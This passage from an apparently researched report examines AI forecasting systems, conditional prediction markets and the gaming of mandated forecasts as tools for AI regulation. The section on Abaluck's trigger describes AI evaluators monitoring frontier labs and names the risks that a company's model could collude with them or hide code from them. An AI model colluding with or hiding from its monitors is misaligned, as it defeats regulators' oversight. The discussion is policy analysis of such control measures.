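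The comparison is loose, since the later survey had a different mix of people and also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. But a fivefold rise should still have been visible. People may exaggerate the importance of a milestone while it is far off. Or the experts may have treated the test as a sign of general progress by 2030, so it meant less when AI passed it early without that progress. Either way, a government that tied new controls to such a milestone should ask the panel again on the day AI reaches it.

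In February 2026 the Swift Centre, whose forecasters also estimated the chance that pacing would delay powerful AI, launched a competition to turn forecasts into advice. Entrants received forecasts for five AI-related scenarios, from autonomous weapons to effects on jobs, and used them to write a four-page brief for a named political leader, with options and a recommendation. Judges with government and policy experience graded the 29 entries. The organiser reasoned that an official may have 15 minutes to read a brief and two days to make a recommendation.

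The organiser described policy advice as two predictions, one about what is likely to happen and one about how an intervention would change it, and complained that reports seldom make either explicit. The competition supplied numbers for the first prediction but left the second to the entrants' arguments, and the judges' grades can't show whether those arguments were right. A follow-up could ask the same forecasters to estimate the effect of the winning recommendations.

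### AI systems as forecasters

Panels are slow and expensive, which is a serious objection to requiring forecasts for every bill. AI systems may soon remove that objection. The institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters using Brier scores, where lower is better. At one point the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081. The gap later narrowed to 0.017, and the institute projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

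In July 2026, earlier than expected, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, which no AI had done before.

The human results in that comparison date from 2024, and the institute adjusts for the gap with a statistical method that becomes less reliable over time. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, calls the comparison a race against a frozen snapshot. Live contests give nearly the same results, though. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters at Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points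 a question, down from about 20 points a year earlier and well within chance. Four of the professionals still ranked above every individual bot.

On its market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in August, in *The Copier Line*, that 442 of the forecasters with enough settled questions had scored worse than that price. None had clearly beaten it after correction for the 527 tests run at once. A system can therefore score well by copying the market and adjusting a little. A new clause in an AI bill has no market price to copy, so success on these questions is weaker evidence than it seems that a system can forecast the effects of laws.

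Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Researchers there expect gradual improvement and are building a better test. Alexander also describes a way to get from a conditional forecast toward a causal one. The system forecasts every combination of the circumstances that might both prompt a policy and affect its outcome, then compares cases that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel but manageable for a machine. At least one company does something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works, and the method fails if the list omits an important circumstance.

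Alexander notes that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a handful of famous open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI had solved one by November. Almost every forecast about frontier regulation depends on how capable AI will be, so this error would carry over into the baseline.

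### Predicting which policies pass and whom they affect

PolicyCast, the dataset of 1,260 AI policies behind *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, includes a test in which models predict whether each of 99 bills with known outcomes passed. The score is the average of the share of adopted bills and the share of failed bills predicted correctly, so guessing earns 0.5. A rule based only on whether a bill was in the US Congress scored 0.86, because federal bills nearly always fail. A model given the bill's text scored 0.80, and adding earlier events, such as previous versions or votes, raised its score to 0.89. Forecasts of passage should therefore start with the legislature's record and treat the text as secondary.

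The same study tested predictions of who would gain and who would lose. A small model that the researchers had trained on earlier policies scored 0.85 out of 1 at telling benefit from harm, against 0.38 for always giving the more common answer. Much larger models without that training scored at least 0.17 lower than the small model. This shows that a forecaster can learn from past policies. But the model predicted only whether a policy would help or harm a group, not how much. Human labellers agreed on only 72% of cases, rising to 95% when both saw a clear benefit or harm.

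Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, used a language model to rewrite stories of AI harm as if certain measures were in force, then to rate how much less severe the harm seemed. An algorithm searched for good combinations of measures, weighing these ratings against cost and public support. For one harm, there were more than two billion possible combinations. Barnett and colleagues say the method measures perceived harm reduction and that policymakers should use it only to decide what to study further. A proposer who offered such a rating as a forecast would be reporting simulated public opinion about a measure instead of predicting its effects.

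### Abaluck's trigger

Abaluck wants AI forecasts to do more than inform a debate. In his plan, forecasts would decide when the government steps in:

1. A government agency or its contractor builds several forecasting systems, called evaluators, on different frontier models.
2. The evaluators get read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company.
3. Each evaluator independently estimates the chance of named disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the company carries on as planned.
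4. If the estimates cross a threshold, frontier development pauses while people audit the company. It resumes once the forecast risk of resuming has stayed low for a fixed period.

The main advantage of the evaluators is their inside access. An outside panel learns of a dangerous ability after a company announces it, whereas an evaluator could detect it as it emerges during training. Abaluck would run the evaluators in secure environments without an outgoing network connection, so that one company's model could not leak another's secrets. They would release only their probabilities, along with sealed explanations for the regulator. To make collusion harder, companies would not know which models were evaluating them, and any sign of communication between a company's model and an evaluator would trigger an alarm. Abaluck concedes that it is probably impossible to completely prevent frontier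 models from hiding code from the evaluators.

Abaluck also does not set the threshold, saying only that a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a year would demand immediate action and that the right level needs separate study. A regulator would have to combine several risks into one headline figure, and he suggests it might use the highest. That could understate the danger. If four unrelated disasters each have a 4% chance, the highest figure is 4%, but the chance that at least one happens is about 15%.

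Abaluck wrote when he published the plan in June 2026 that the best models still trailed proven superforecasters, and he wanted human forecasts alongside the automated ones until the models caught up. ForecastBench results a month later suggested that the models had caught up on ordinary questions. But the evaluators would face conditional questions about rare events, where the evidence on the models is worse. All the models that Lee and colleagues tested on rare events in a simulated city gave average forecasts of at least 5%, so a 5% threshold would have triggered a pause with every one of them.

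The habit of underestimating AI progress has the opposite effect. An evaluator could overestimate the probability of disaster from today's models and still fail to foresee the jump in ability that makes the next one dangerous. The two errors will not reliably cancel, and a company or a regulator could cite whichever suited it. Abaluck's tests on frequent events would expose some of these errors, and he wants to see whether the evaluators can beat superforecasters and prediction markets on the same questions. He says the companies could pilot the programme themselves. A year of such forecasts would give a regulator the record it needs to correct the evaluators' errors before a forecast on a dashboard could stop a training run.

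## Conditional prediction markets

Abaluck's plan gets its forecasts from a regulator's machines, while a prediction market gets them from anyone willing to bet. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 9 cents implies a chance of about 9%. In a conditional prediction market, the exchange cancels every trade if a given condition, such as the passage of a law, isn't met. In principle, two such markets could supply both the forecast with a law and the baseline forecast without it.

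### How the contract works

*Prediction market does not imply causation*, by the blogger Dynomight (2022), uses a climate treaty to explain the contract. One person stakes $9 that emissions will rise over ten years, and another stakes $1 that they will fall. If the treaty becomes law, the winner takes both stakes after ten years; otherwise, both people get their money back. When many people trade and the odds settle at nine to one, the market's estimate is a 90% chance that emissions will rise if the treaty becomes law. A second market, which refunds everyone if the treaty becomes law, estimates the chance that emissions will rise without it.

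The forecasts for the MONITOR Act fit the same form. A trader pays 6 cents for a contract on a $500 million cyberattack by the end of 2030, on condition that Congress enacts the law by the end of 2027. If Congress doesn't enact it by then, the trader gets the 6 cents back. The trader therefore has to guess only what will happen if the law passes, not whether it will pass.

The economist Robin Hanson's 2002 slides *Conditional Markets* show another way to get the same number, using the example of a war that might follow the movement of US troops. An exchange can sell one contract that pays if Congress enacts the law and another that pays if Congress enacts it and an attack follows. If the first costs 33 cents and the second 2 cents, the chance of an attack given the law is 2 ÷ 33, or about 6%.

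### Choosing policies by price

Hanson proposed in 1999 that organisations use prices in conditional prediction markets to make decisions, and called this a decision market. In a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy (2014), he suggested that an aid agency could compare projects by asking traders how much each would cut the death rate in a region. He also wanted markets on the share prices of the 500 largest American companies, conditional on whether each company's chief executive left in the next quarter.

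Futarchy is Hanson's name for government by conditional prediction markets. Citizens still vote on what the country should aim for, and their representatives turn those aims into a measure of welfare. Traders then bet on what the measure will be if a proposed policy passes and if it fails, and the government adopts the policy if the price is clearly higher for passing. A futarchy considering licensing would first have to decide how much economic growth it would give up to avoid one percentage point of catastrophic risk. Traders would only estimate how licensing would affect growth and risk.

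In 2004, the legal scholar Michael Abramowicz proposed a narrower use called predictive cost-benefit analysis. Traders would bet on how independent assessors will estimate a rule's costs and benefits some years after an agency makes it. The agency could not skew this forecast towards the rule it already preferred, as it can with its own assessment. The plan would also guarantee the later study, which agencies seldom carry out. But the assessors would still have to estimate what would have happened without the rule, so the price is a forecast of expert opinion, much like an answer under reciprocal scoring.

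### How a helpful law can look harmful

A price estimates what will happen given that a law passes, which can differ from what the law will cause. Suppose a country is equally likely to be in a danger state or a calm one. Without the law, the chance of a serious AI attack is 40% in the danger state and 5% in the calm state. The law halves both, to 20% and 2.5%. Legislators know from secret briefings which state the country is in, but traders don't. The legislature passes the law 90% of the time in the danger state and 10% of the time in the calm state.

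A trader who learns that the law has passed should conclude that the country is probably in danger. The correct prices are therefore:

> with the law: 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 2.5% = 18.25%
>
> without the law: 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5% = 8.5%

The law appears to more than double the risk, although it halves the risk in both states. A fair comparison weights the states equally and gives a risk of 11.25% with the law and 22.5% without it. The misleading result arises even though nobody has made a mistake or tried to cheat, and a trader who bet on the fair numbers would lose money.

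The reversal occurs only if the link between danger and legislation is fairly strong. If the legislature passes the law with probability *q* in danger and 1 − *q* in calm, the two prices are equal when *q* is about 71%. Below that, the law looks helpful, but less so than it is. At 60%, the prices are 13% and 19%, so the market shows a cut of six points instead of eleven. AI laws probably have such a link, since legislators tend to act after frightening incidents and briefings.

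Dynomight found a real market with the same ambiguity. In 2022, traders on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, put the chance of a nuclear launch that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. The implied chance without one was 5.4%. A no-fly zone could have led to clashes between NATO and Russian aircraft. But a declaration would also have revealed that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought, and such leaders might have taken other risks. The prices don't show how much of the difference came from each explanation.

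### Dynomight against Hanson

Hanson began discussing this problem in 1999 under the name decision selection bias. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post, describes an election in which a society that follows market prices makes the wrong choice. Dynomight sharpened the argument in 2025 in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, claiming that letting the market make the decision doesn't help either.

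The argument starts with a bent coin that is equally likely to land heads 20% or 60% of the time, so the best guess is 40%. (These numbers simplify Dynomight's.) A contract pays $1 for heads, but a machine first scans the coin and cancels the bet if the chance of heads is below half. A buyer should pay up to 60 cents, because the bet goes ahead only if the coin's chance of heads is 60%. A market that cancels trades when the price is low protects buyers in a similar way, though less reliably. Other traders may discover that the chance of heads is only 20% and push the price down, and the buyer then gets a refund.

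Dynomight then showed that the worse option can have the higher price. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. When the markets close, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price and refunds bets on the other. Traders should pay more for B, because if somebody finds out that it always lands tails, its price will collapse and the traders will get their money back.

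Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, ran this experiment and revealed the truth about coin B 24 hours before trading closed. Traders pushed coin B to about 90%, according to the Manifold newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. The newsletter calls the set-up contrived, partly because real policies seldom have a fixed date on which the truth comes out. But information often arrives between the start of trading and a vote. A bill can wait in committee for a year, and a serious AI incident in that time would change both the prices and the votes.

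In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepted that prices would be badly biased in both the coin market and a second version that could close on any day. He attributed the bias to decisions made using information that arrives after traders have set a price. He argued that organisers can avoid this by announcing the decision date and holding the market immediately before the decision. If nobody knows when the decision will come, they can hold a market before each possible date and include "wait" as one of the options.

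Hanson's reply works for the coins. By the time Bailey's markets closed, the truth about B was public and the prices were right, as Dynomight acknowledged. The inflated price would mislead only someone who relied on it earlier. Campaigners and committees would rely on early prices, because they want to know months before a vote whether a bill is worth supporting.

### Remedies, with numbers

*Decision Selection Bias*, another of Hanson's posts, suggests that people with the decision-makers' information should trade, or that the decision-makers should publish what they know. In the example of the two states, traders who learned that the country was in danger would price the attack at 20% with the law and 40% without it. Neither step is easy for AI legislation, because governments keep briefings on cyberattacks secret for good reasons, and US law restricts members of Congress from trading on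 what they learn in office.

In *Mantic Monday* (January 2026), Scott Alexander proposed a second layer of markets, in which people bet today on what the conditional prices will be the day before the decision. By then the country's state should be public, so the contracts for the licence will trade at either 20% and 40% or 2.5% and 5%. Each pair is equally likely, so today's prices in the second layer should be the fair ones, 11.25% and 22.5%. Alexander admits that some bias would remain if voters or legislators still knew something on the last day that traders didn't.

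The most reliable remedy is to make some decisions at random. Dynomight's version uses a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, the organiser refunds every bet and decides however they like, including by looking at the prices. If it lands on 20, the bets count and a coin flip makes the decision. Traders then have no reason to consider what the decision might reveal, since their bets count only when it is random.

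Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that would otherwise pass, because he considers it less harmful to block some changes at random than to impose changes that nobody wanted. A reader asked whether the market would also have to count only the random rejections, and in the two-state example it would. If the contract "without the law" pays after every rejection, its price rises only from 8.5% to 9.8%, because ordinary rejections in calm times still outnumber the random ones by 18 to one. If it pays only after random rejections, its price is 36.5%, twice the 18.25% with the law. Both prices then apply to the circumstances in which the legislature would have passed the law.

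| Market design | Price with the law | Price without it | How the law looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditional market | 18.25% | 8.5% | Harmful |
| 5% random rejection, every rejection counts | 18.25% | 9.8% | Harmful |
| 5% random rejection, only random ones count | 18.25% | 36.5% | Halves the risk |
| Bets count only after a coin flip | 11.25% | 22.5% | Halves the risk |
| Bets on the last day's prices | 11.25% | 22.5% | Halves the risk |
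| Trading once the danger is public | 20% | 40% | Halves the risk |

Legislatures will not decide at random whether to pass the MONITOR Act. For elections, Hanson has suggested a substitute for randomization, a market that pays only if the vote is nearly tied, because the winner of a tied vote is close to random. The same contract could cover a Senate vote decided by one or two senators. Dynomight objects that a narrow result can have effects of its own. For example, companies might invest less in complying with a licensing law that passed by one vote, because it might face repeal two years later.

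Regulators can randomise smaller decisions. Dynomight suggests opening markets on a hundred proposed trials, funding five at random, refunding the bets on the other 95, and using the prices in those markets to choose ten more. An AI regulator could open markets on how many serious faults each of forty possible testing requirements for model releases would uncover, try two of the requirements at random, and use the prices for the other 38 to decide what to try next. The outcomes would be known within a year, although the forecasts would concern testing and not catastrophe.

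Abramowicz's plan also handles selection fairly well, because his assessors estimate the effect itself. They would report a cut of 20 points if the legislature acted when danger was high and 2.5 points if it acted when danger was low. The price conditional on adoption would then imply a cut of about 18 points. This has the right sign but is larger than the 11-point average, because the legislature mostly acts when danger is high.

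### Why honest forecasts need some chance

Selection is a problem even when everyone bets honestly, but decision markets can also give an expert a reason to lie. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash et al., 2011) describes a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market currently gives A a 60% chance and B an 80% chance, while an expert believes the right numbers are 70% and 80%. An honest expert would earn nothing, because the manager would hire B, whose forecast the expert already agrees with. If the expert instead pushes B's number below 70%, the manager hires A and pays the expert for improving A's forecast. The market never scores the false forecast for B because B isn't hired.

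Chen, Ruberry, Shnayder and colleagues prove that this problem can't be fully solved if any option is certain to be rejected. They study scoring rules under which an expert who cares only about the payment from a forecast does strictly best by reporting their true beliefs. Such a rule exists if and only if every option has some chance of being chosen, whatever the final forecasts are. If an option has no chance, two experts who disagree only about that option expect the same payment for the same report, so no payment rule can make honesty strictly best for both.

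They also show how to pay honestly when every option does have a chance. The organiser divides each score by the probability of the option that was chosen:

> payment = (ordinary score for the chosen option) ÷ (probability of choosing it)

An option with a 5% chance of being chosen is scored one time in twenty, but at twenty times the usual stakes. On average, each forecast counts as much as it would in an ordinary prediction market, whatever the manager does, so the expert gains nothing by steering the decision. Dynomight's 2022 post describes a similar method, in which a ten-sided die cancels nine out of ten bets on an unpromising option and the tenth pays ten times as much.

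Making a bad decision less likely therefore increases the amount the market's organiser could lose. An organiser who would lose at most $10,000 in ordinary use could lose $1 million if one option had only a 1% chance of being chosen. If that chance can shrink towards zero, the possible loss has no limit.

Dynomight reached a similar conclusion in 2025 with a different argument. The post proves that if low prices cancel the bets, no payout formula based on the price paid, the final price and the outcome can make traders always bid what they believe. Every such formula pays two people the same even if they disagree completely about what a cancelled policy would have done.

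Each way around the theorem has a drawback. Earlier work cited by Chen and colleagues showed that a single expert who only has to name the best option can be paid to answer honestly, but the decision-maker then loses the combined knowledge of many traders. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring experts on a related quantity that people can observe whichever option is chosen. For an audit rule, this might be the result of a trial that the regulator will run on an older model whether or not the rule is adopted. How well this method works depends on how well the trial predicts the rule's effects.

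Chen and colleagues also leave out any stake experts have in the decision itself, and an AI company facing a licensing law has a very large one.

### What the markets have done so far

Before the 1996 presidential election, the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange at the University of Iowa, ran contracts that paid according to the vote shares of Bill Clinton and his opponent, conditional on whom the Republicans nominated. The economists Joyce Berg and Thomas Rietz later argued that a party could use such prices to choose its candidate, and that these prices suggested Bob Dole was a weak one. Dole won the nomination and lost the election, so only the forecasts conditional on his nomination could be checked against the result.

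In 2024, users of the sites PredictIt and Metaculus forecast that President Biden would leave the race, weeks before most commentators did, and that his withdrawal would improve the Democrats' chances, according to Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*. Biden withdrew and the Democrats lost, but the forecast that withdrawal would help may still have been right, since nobody knows how he would have done if he had stayed in.

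The most ambitious government project, the Policy Analysis Market, never opened. Hanson helped design it with money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It would have let people bet on political and military events in the Middle East, including the consequences of American decisions. In July 2003 two senators denounced it as a betting parlour for terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day. A market on whether an AI-assisted attack will kill thousands of people would invite the same reaction. Alexander notes that American regulators accept sports betting but dislike markets that might seem insensitive, such as bets on wars.

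Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied private markets at Google, Ford and a third firm. Few people traded and the prizes were small, but the markets still beat the firms' own experts, cutting the squared error by up to a quarter. Most of the questions were ordinary forecasts, such as sales, but Ford also asked employees how well a proposed car feature would do if tested on consumers. Paying out on the test results would have revealed them to the traders, so Ford settled the contracts on trading prices instead, which meant that payouts did not depend on the results. Asterisk describes the record of corporate markets as mixed.

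Cryptocurrency projects are the main users of futarchy proper. They often run as DAOs (decentralised autonomous organisations), whose members manage shared funds through software. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* gives the example of a proposal on MetaDAO, a platform for such groups, to "cut rewards by 70%" with a pass threshold of 3%. Traders buy and sell the group's token in two markets, one where trades take effect only if the proposal passes and one where they take effect only if it fails. The proposal passes if the token's price is at least 3% higher in the first market than in the second.

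The amounts traded are small. MetaDAO's markets generated $2.26 million in cumulative trading after the platform relaunched in May 2024, according to Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy*. One group, Sanctum, attracted 1,648 participants to its first four votes, though Galaxy warns that some may have been hoping for free tokens. Participation elsewhere was low. GnosisDAO, another group, aimed for more than ten users and 20,000 in trading volume per market in its pilot, according to Goverland. MetaDAO's founder said he had not foreseen how hard people would find it to learn the system, according to Blockworks' *Futarchy needs ‘one great success’ to become Solana’s go-to governance model*.

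These are also the easiest cases for futarchy, because the goal is a token price that anyone can read at any moment. Even so, *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways for a proposer to push up the "pass" price without creating value, and concludes that human reviewers must screen proposals. No single price measures the goal of an AI law, and the law's main benefit may take years to show.

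The public is more interested in betting on subjects other than AI governance, such as sports, which made up 81% of monthly trading on Kalshi and 37% on Polymarket by January 2026. Traders on Polymarket had also bet more than $100 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit. Alexander listed questions that important disagreements depend on, including whether selling American chips to China would help it win the AI race, and observed that such questions are often long-term, conditional or hard to settle. The Metaculus workshop posed a conditional question about controls on AI hardware to a small panel instead of a market.

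### Refunds, interest and thin trading

Long deadlines discourage traders, and refunds make this worse. In an example from the Manifold newsletter, a conditional market stands at 50% when a trader thinks the right number is 80%. Half the time the condition will fail and the exchange will return the stake without interest. The trader's expected gain is still 30% over about four years, or more than 6% a year, which is better than the newsletter's alternative of a savings account at 4%. The case against trading is much stronger for the small probabilities that matter in AI policy.

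Suppose the contract on a cyberattack under the MONITOR Act stands at 9% at the end of 2026, and a trader is sure that the right number is 6%. The trader can pay 91 cents for a contract that pays $1 if no attack happens. If the Act has a one-in-three chance of passing by the end of 2027, the expected gain before lost interest is one cent. At a 4% interest rate, the trader loses 3.6 cents of interest if the Act doesn't pass and the exchange refunds the money after a year, and 15.5 cents if the Act passes and the money stays locked up until the end of 2030. The average loss is 7.6 cents. Even a trader certain that there would be no attack would expect to gain only three cents before lost interest. The price could therefore stay three points too high for years, an error as large as the whole effect the Act's supporter predicted. An exchange could remove most of this obstacle by paying interest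 on stakes.

Random decisions have the same drawback. With Dynomight's 20-sided die, nineteen in twenty bets are refunded, so the price would have to be much further off for a trader's research to be worthwhile.

Thin trading makes the problem worse. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* finds that only stories that are already large attract enough traders to make prices informative, and that health and climate questions have done poorly. Conditional markets split the few traders further. Congress had three serious frontier AI bills in December 2026, so pricing every combination of passage and failure would take eight markets for each outcome. Most of those markets would almost certainly end in refunds.

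### Manipulation

Defenders of prediction markets argue that when a manipulator pushes a price away from the truth, other traders can profit by correcting it. Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter ran a laboratory experiment in which some traders earned more if the price ended high, but the others allowed for this and prices stayed just as accurate. But in a larger field test, Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi randomly moved the prices of 817 Manifold markets and could still detect the effect 60 days later, though it had partly faded. Markets with more traders were harder to move. Real-money markets might correct errors faster than Manifold, which uses play money, but a market on a clause in an AI bill would probably have few traders too.

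A conditional market also protects manipulators in a way that an ordinary market does not. A company that wants to stop the MONITOR Act could buy contracts that pay if an attack happens under it. If the higher price makes the Act look dangerous and Congress drops it, the exchange refunds the company's whole stake. Traders who bet against the company also get only their money back, so they earn nothing for being right. The company loses money only if the manipulation fails. A supporter of the Act could likewise make the baseline look worse by buying contracts that pay if an attack happens without the Act. The supporter would get the same refund if the Act passed, but would be less well protected because that market settles if Congress does nothing.

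Campaigners can benefit from trading in these markets without changing the decision. K&L Gates' *2026 Mid Year Prediction Market Report* (2026) cites research on the risk that governments, advocacy groups and large traders will trade to shape public expectations, since news outlets quote the prices.

People can also tamper with the result. In one Polymarket contract, traders bet on whether Russia would capture a small Ukrainian town, as shown on maps from the Institute for the Study of War. A few hours before the deadline, the map changed to show a capture that had not happened, and the contract paid out. The institute called the change unapproved and fired a staff member. A contract on AI incidents that relied on one agency's database, or on companies' own reports, would have the same weakness.

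### The call for funded markets

In *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* (2026), the economists Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh ask AI companies, large technology firms and charitable donors to fund markets on the effects of AI. They want contracts on employment and wages in particular occupations one, two and five years ahead, and on what AI systems will be able to do. They consider Polymarket's AI questions, such as which company will have the best model at the end of June, too coarse. Traders avoid markets with little trading, which keeps trading low. A sponsor could break this cycle by paying people to post offers to buy and sell.

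They set four tests for a contract:

- Anyone can check the result objectively.
- The data will keep appearing in the same form until the deadline.
- The quantity is too large for a trader to move.
- Enough people care about the question to trade on it.

Official American figures on about 830 occupations pass the first three tests. A contract on whether AI *caused* a change fails because nobody can observe the cause. Conditional contracts can be settled without establishing cause, since they need only the outcome and the fact that a law passed, but their prices can still reflect causes other than the law, as the example of the two states showed. Contracts on AI laws would therefore need one of the remedies as well as a sponsor.

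The choice of sponsor matters too. AI companies have the money and interest to sponsor markets, but they also have a stake in how a licensing law looks. A reader of the proposal warned that a few large sponsors with similar views could produce a price that suggests confidence but adds no new information. Abaluck suggests that AI companies run internal markets and give employees seed money they must trade. Those employees know a lot about coming models, but many also own shares in the company.

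Fradkin and colleagues don't know how much sponsorship a useful market needs. Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule allows a rough estimate. Under this rule, software always offers to trade, and the sponsor's loss has a fixed limit. If a sponsor opens a yes-or-no market on an attack at 50% and accepts a maximum loss of about $6,900, a trader can raise the market's probability of an attack from 6% to 12% for $660, provided nobody trades against them. To make that change cost $1 million, the sponsor would have to risk about $10.5 million on that market.

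## How a duty to forecast can be gamed or used to block rules

Slanting one's own forecast costs almost nothing, unlike moving a market price. If every AI bill needed a forecast, supporters would write forecasts that made the rule look effective, and opponents would write ones that made it look useless or ruinous. A court or committee that can reject proposals for weak estimates can also use that power to block any proposal it dislikes.

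### Ways to cheat

Both sides can use the same tricks, and most of them break no rule that asks only for "a forecast".

| Method | Supporter of an AI rule | Opponent | What would make it harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | There will be fewer "serious" incidents | Innovation "will suffer" | Written resolution criteria and a scorer with no stake |
| Easy measure | Every licensed developer will publish a safety plan | Developers will spend money on lawyers | A measure that the other side accepts |
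| Very wide range | Between 0 and 100 incidents a year | Between 0 and 50 companies will leave | A score that penalises width |
| Condition that will never be met | If Congress passes the bill without amendment | If regulators enforce every clause to the letter | A forecast for whichever version passes |
| Friendly modeller | A model in which AI labour speeds up research, so waiting periods matter | A model in which only computing power counts, so they don't | Results from a model that the other side picks |
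| Convenient baseline | Incidents will soar without the law | Companies would have fixed the problem anyway | One official baseline for everybody |

Wide ranges are the simplest to deal with. Under the interval score, the penalty for a 90% range is its width plus 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside it. Someone who predicts 0 to 100 incidents scores 100 if the result falls anywhere in that range. Someone who predicts 22 to 40 scores 18 if the result falls inside, and 98 if there are 44 incidents. A narrow range therefore gets a lower penalty than a wide one unless the result falls far outside it.

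Baselines are harder to police, because a forecaster can defend almost any correction to the official data. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes a study of six American workplace safety rules for which OSHA often doubled the published number of deaths to allow for under-reporting. OSHA predicted that a rule on electrical work would cut deaths by 41%, saving 97 lives a year. That figure assumed about 235 deaths a year without the rule, but the researchers could justify only 135. From that baseline, a 41% cut would save about 55 lives a year.

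An advocate can present a favourable forecast even when the modellers are honest. Both models of waiting periods came from researchers who published their assumptions, and an advocate only has to cite one and leave out the other.

### Forecasts for railways

The best evidence of strategic forecasting comes from public works. *A Desire Named Streetcar* (Pickrell 1992) compared forecasts with results for rail projects in eight American cities. Passenger numbers exceeded half the forecast only in Washington, where they were still 28% below it. Baltimore and Portland reached a little under half, and the other five cities less than a third. Construction costs were 17% to more than 150% over budget in the seven cities that had forecast them.

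Pickrell then checked whether bad luck could explain why ridership fell short of the forecasts. He calculated how far the errors in forecasts of population, jobs, fares, train frequency and parking prices would each have thrown off the ridership forecast, assuming the largest plausible effects. Together they explained less than half of the gap everywhere except Buffalo. Forecasting errors also had not shrunk as the models improved over the years.

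He blamed the grant system. In Buffalo, planners expected a busway to cost a total of $51 million a year and a heavy rail line in a tunnel to cost $91 million. After federal subsidies, the local share would have been $40 million for the busway or $46 million for the rail line. A city that saves only $6 million a year by choosing the busway has little reason to question how many people will ride the rail line.

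In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl studied 258 transport projects worth $90 billion and concluded that error could not explain the low cost estimates, and that the best explanation was "strategic misrepresentation, i.e., lying". *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) gives average errors in cost forecasts of 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Rail projects attracted about half the forecast number of passengers, and demand forecasts had not improved in 30 years. According to *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022), political motives are likely to matter most on the largest projects, where pressure from above is greatest.

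Some forecasts are certainly meant to deceive. Harrington and colleagues retell the story of Robert Moses, the New York official who won approval for public works with absurdly low estimates and asked for more money once construction was under way. But the argument that lying is the general cause of overoptimistic forecasts depends on ruling out honest error, and results can also fall short of honest forecasts when somebody picks the proposal with the best forecast. Suppose ten possible testing rules would each cut AI incidents by 10%, and honest forecasts of the cut miss by about four percentage points either way. The best of the ten forecasts will be about 16% on average, but the chosen rule will still cut incidents by only 10%. A gap between forecast and result is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, and a legislature that compares many proposals should mark down the winner's forecast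 even if it trusts the forecaster.

According to Simon, in *Let's Make Forecast and Actual Comparisons Fair*, the American Public Transit Association responded to the criticism in Pickrell's earlier government report by questioning the motives behind it. Some of Pickrell's comparisons were indeed early. He had to compare Sacramento's forecast for 2000 with passenger numbers from 1990.

### What a false number costs

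Suppose a supporter believes a rule would leave a 16% risk of a serious incident but states 5%. By the formula given earlier, this worsens the supporter's expected Brier score by (0.16 − 0.05)² = 0.0121. An honest forecast of 16% would already have an expected score of 0.1344 because the outcome is uncertain, so lying makes the expected score only 9% worse.

When a harm is rare, scoring forecasts by results usually favors people who understate the risk over people who overstate it. If the chance of an incident is 16%, there is an 84% chance that it doesn't happen, and then a dishonest forecast of 5% scores 0.0025 against 0.0256 for the honest one, where lower is better. An opponent who exaggerates the risk to 27% looks worse than an honest rival 84% of the time, even though both dishonest forecasts score 0.0121 worse than the honest one on average.

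Repeated forecasts would eventually expose the supporter. If another forecaster says 16% every time, the gap between their scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of about 0.081, nearly seven times its average. After about 120 independent forecasts, all shaded by the same amount, a one-sided test at the 5% level would have only an even chance of catching the supporter. An 80% chance would take about 275 forecasts.

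A scorer can do much better by counting how many of the forecast events happen. Of 40 events forecast at 5%, about two should happen. If the true chance is 16%, about six will, and the scorer would see five or more nearly 80% of the time. Five is enough to reject the 5% claim at the same level of significance. Comparing Brier scores takes more forecasts because forecasts of 5% and 16% score equally well when events happen 10.5% of the time, so the scorer has to show that the true rate is above 10.5%, not just above 5%.

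Both tests assume that the supporter shades every forecast. A cleverer supporter would answer 119 minor questions honestly and lie about the bill. The good record would make the lie more persuasive, and the lie would worsen the supporter's average score over the 120 questions by 0.0001.

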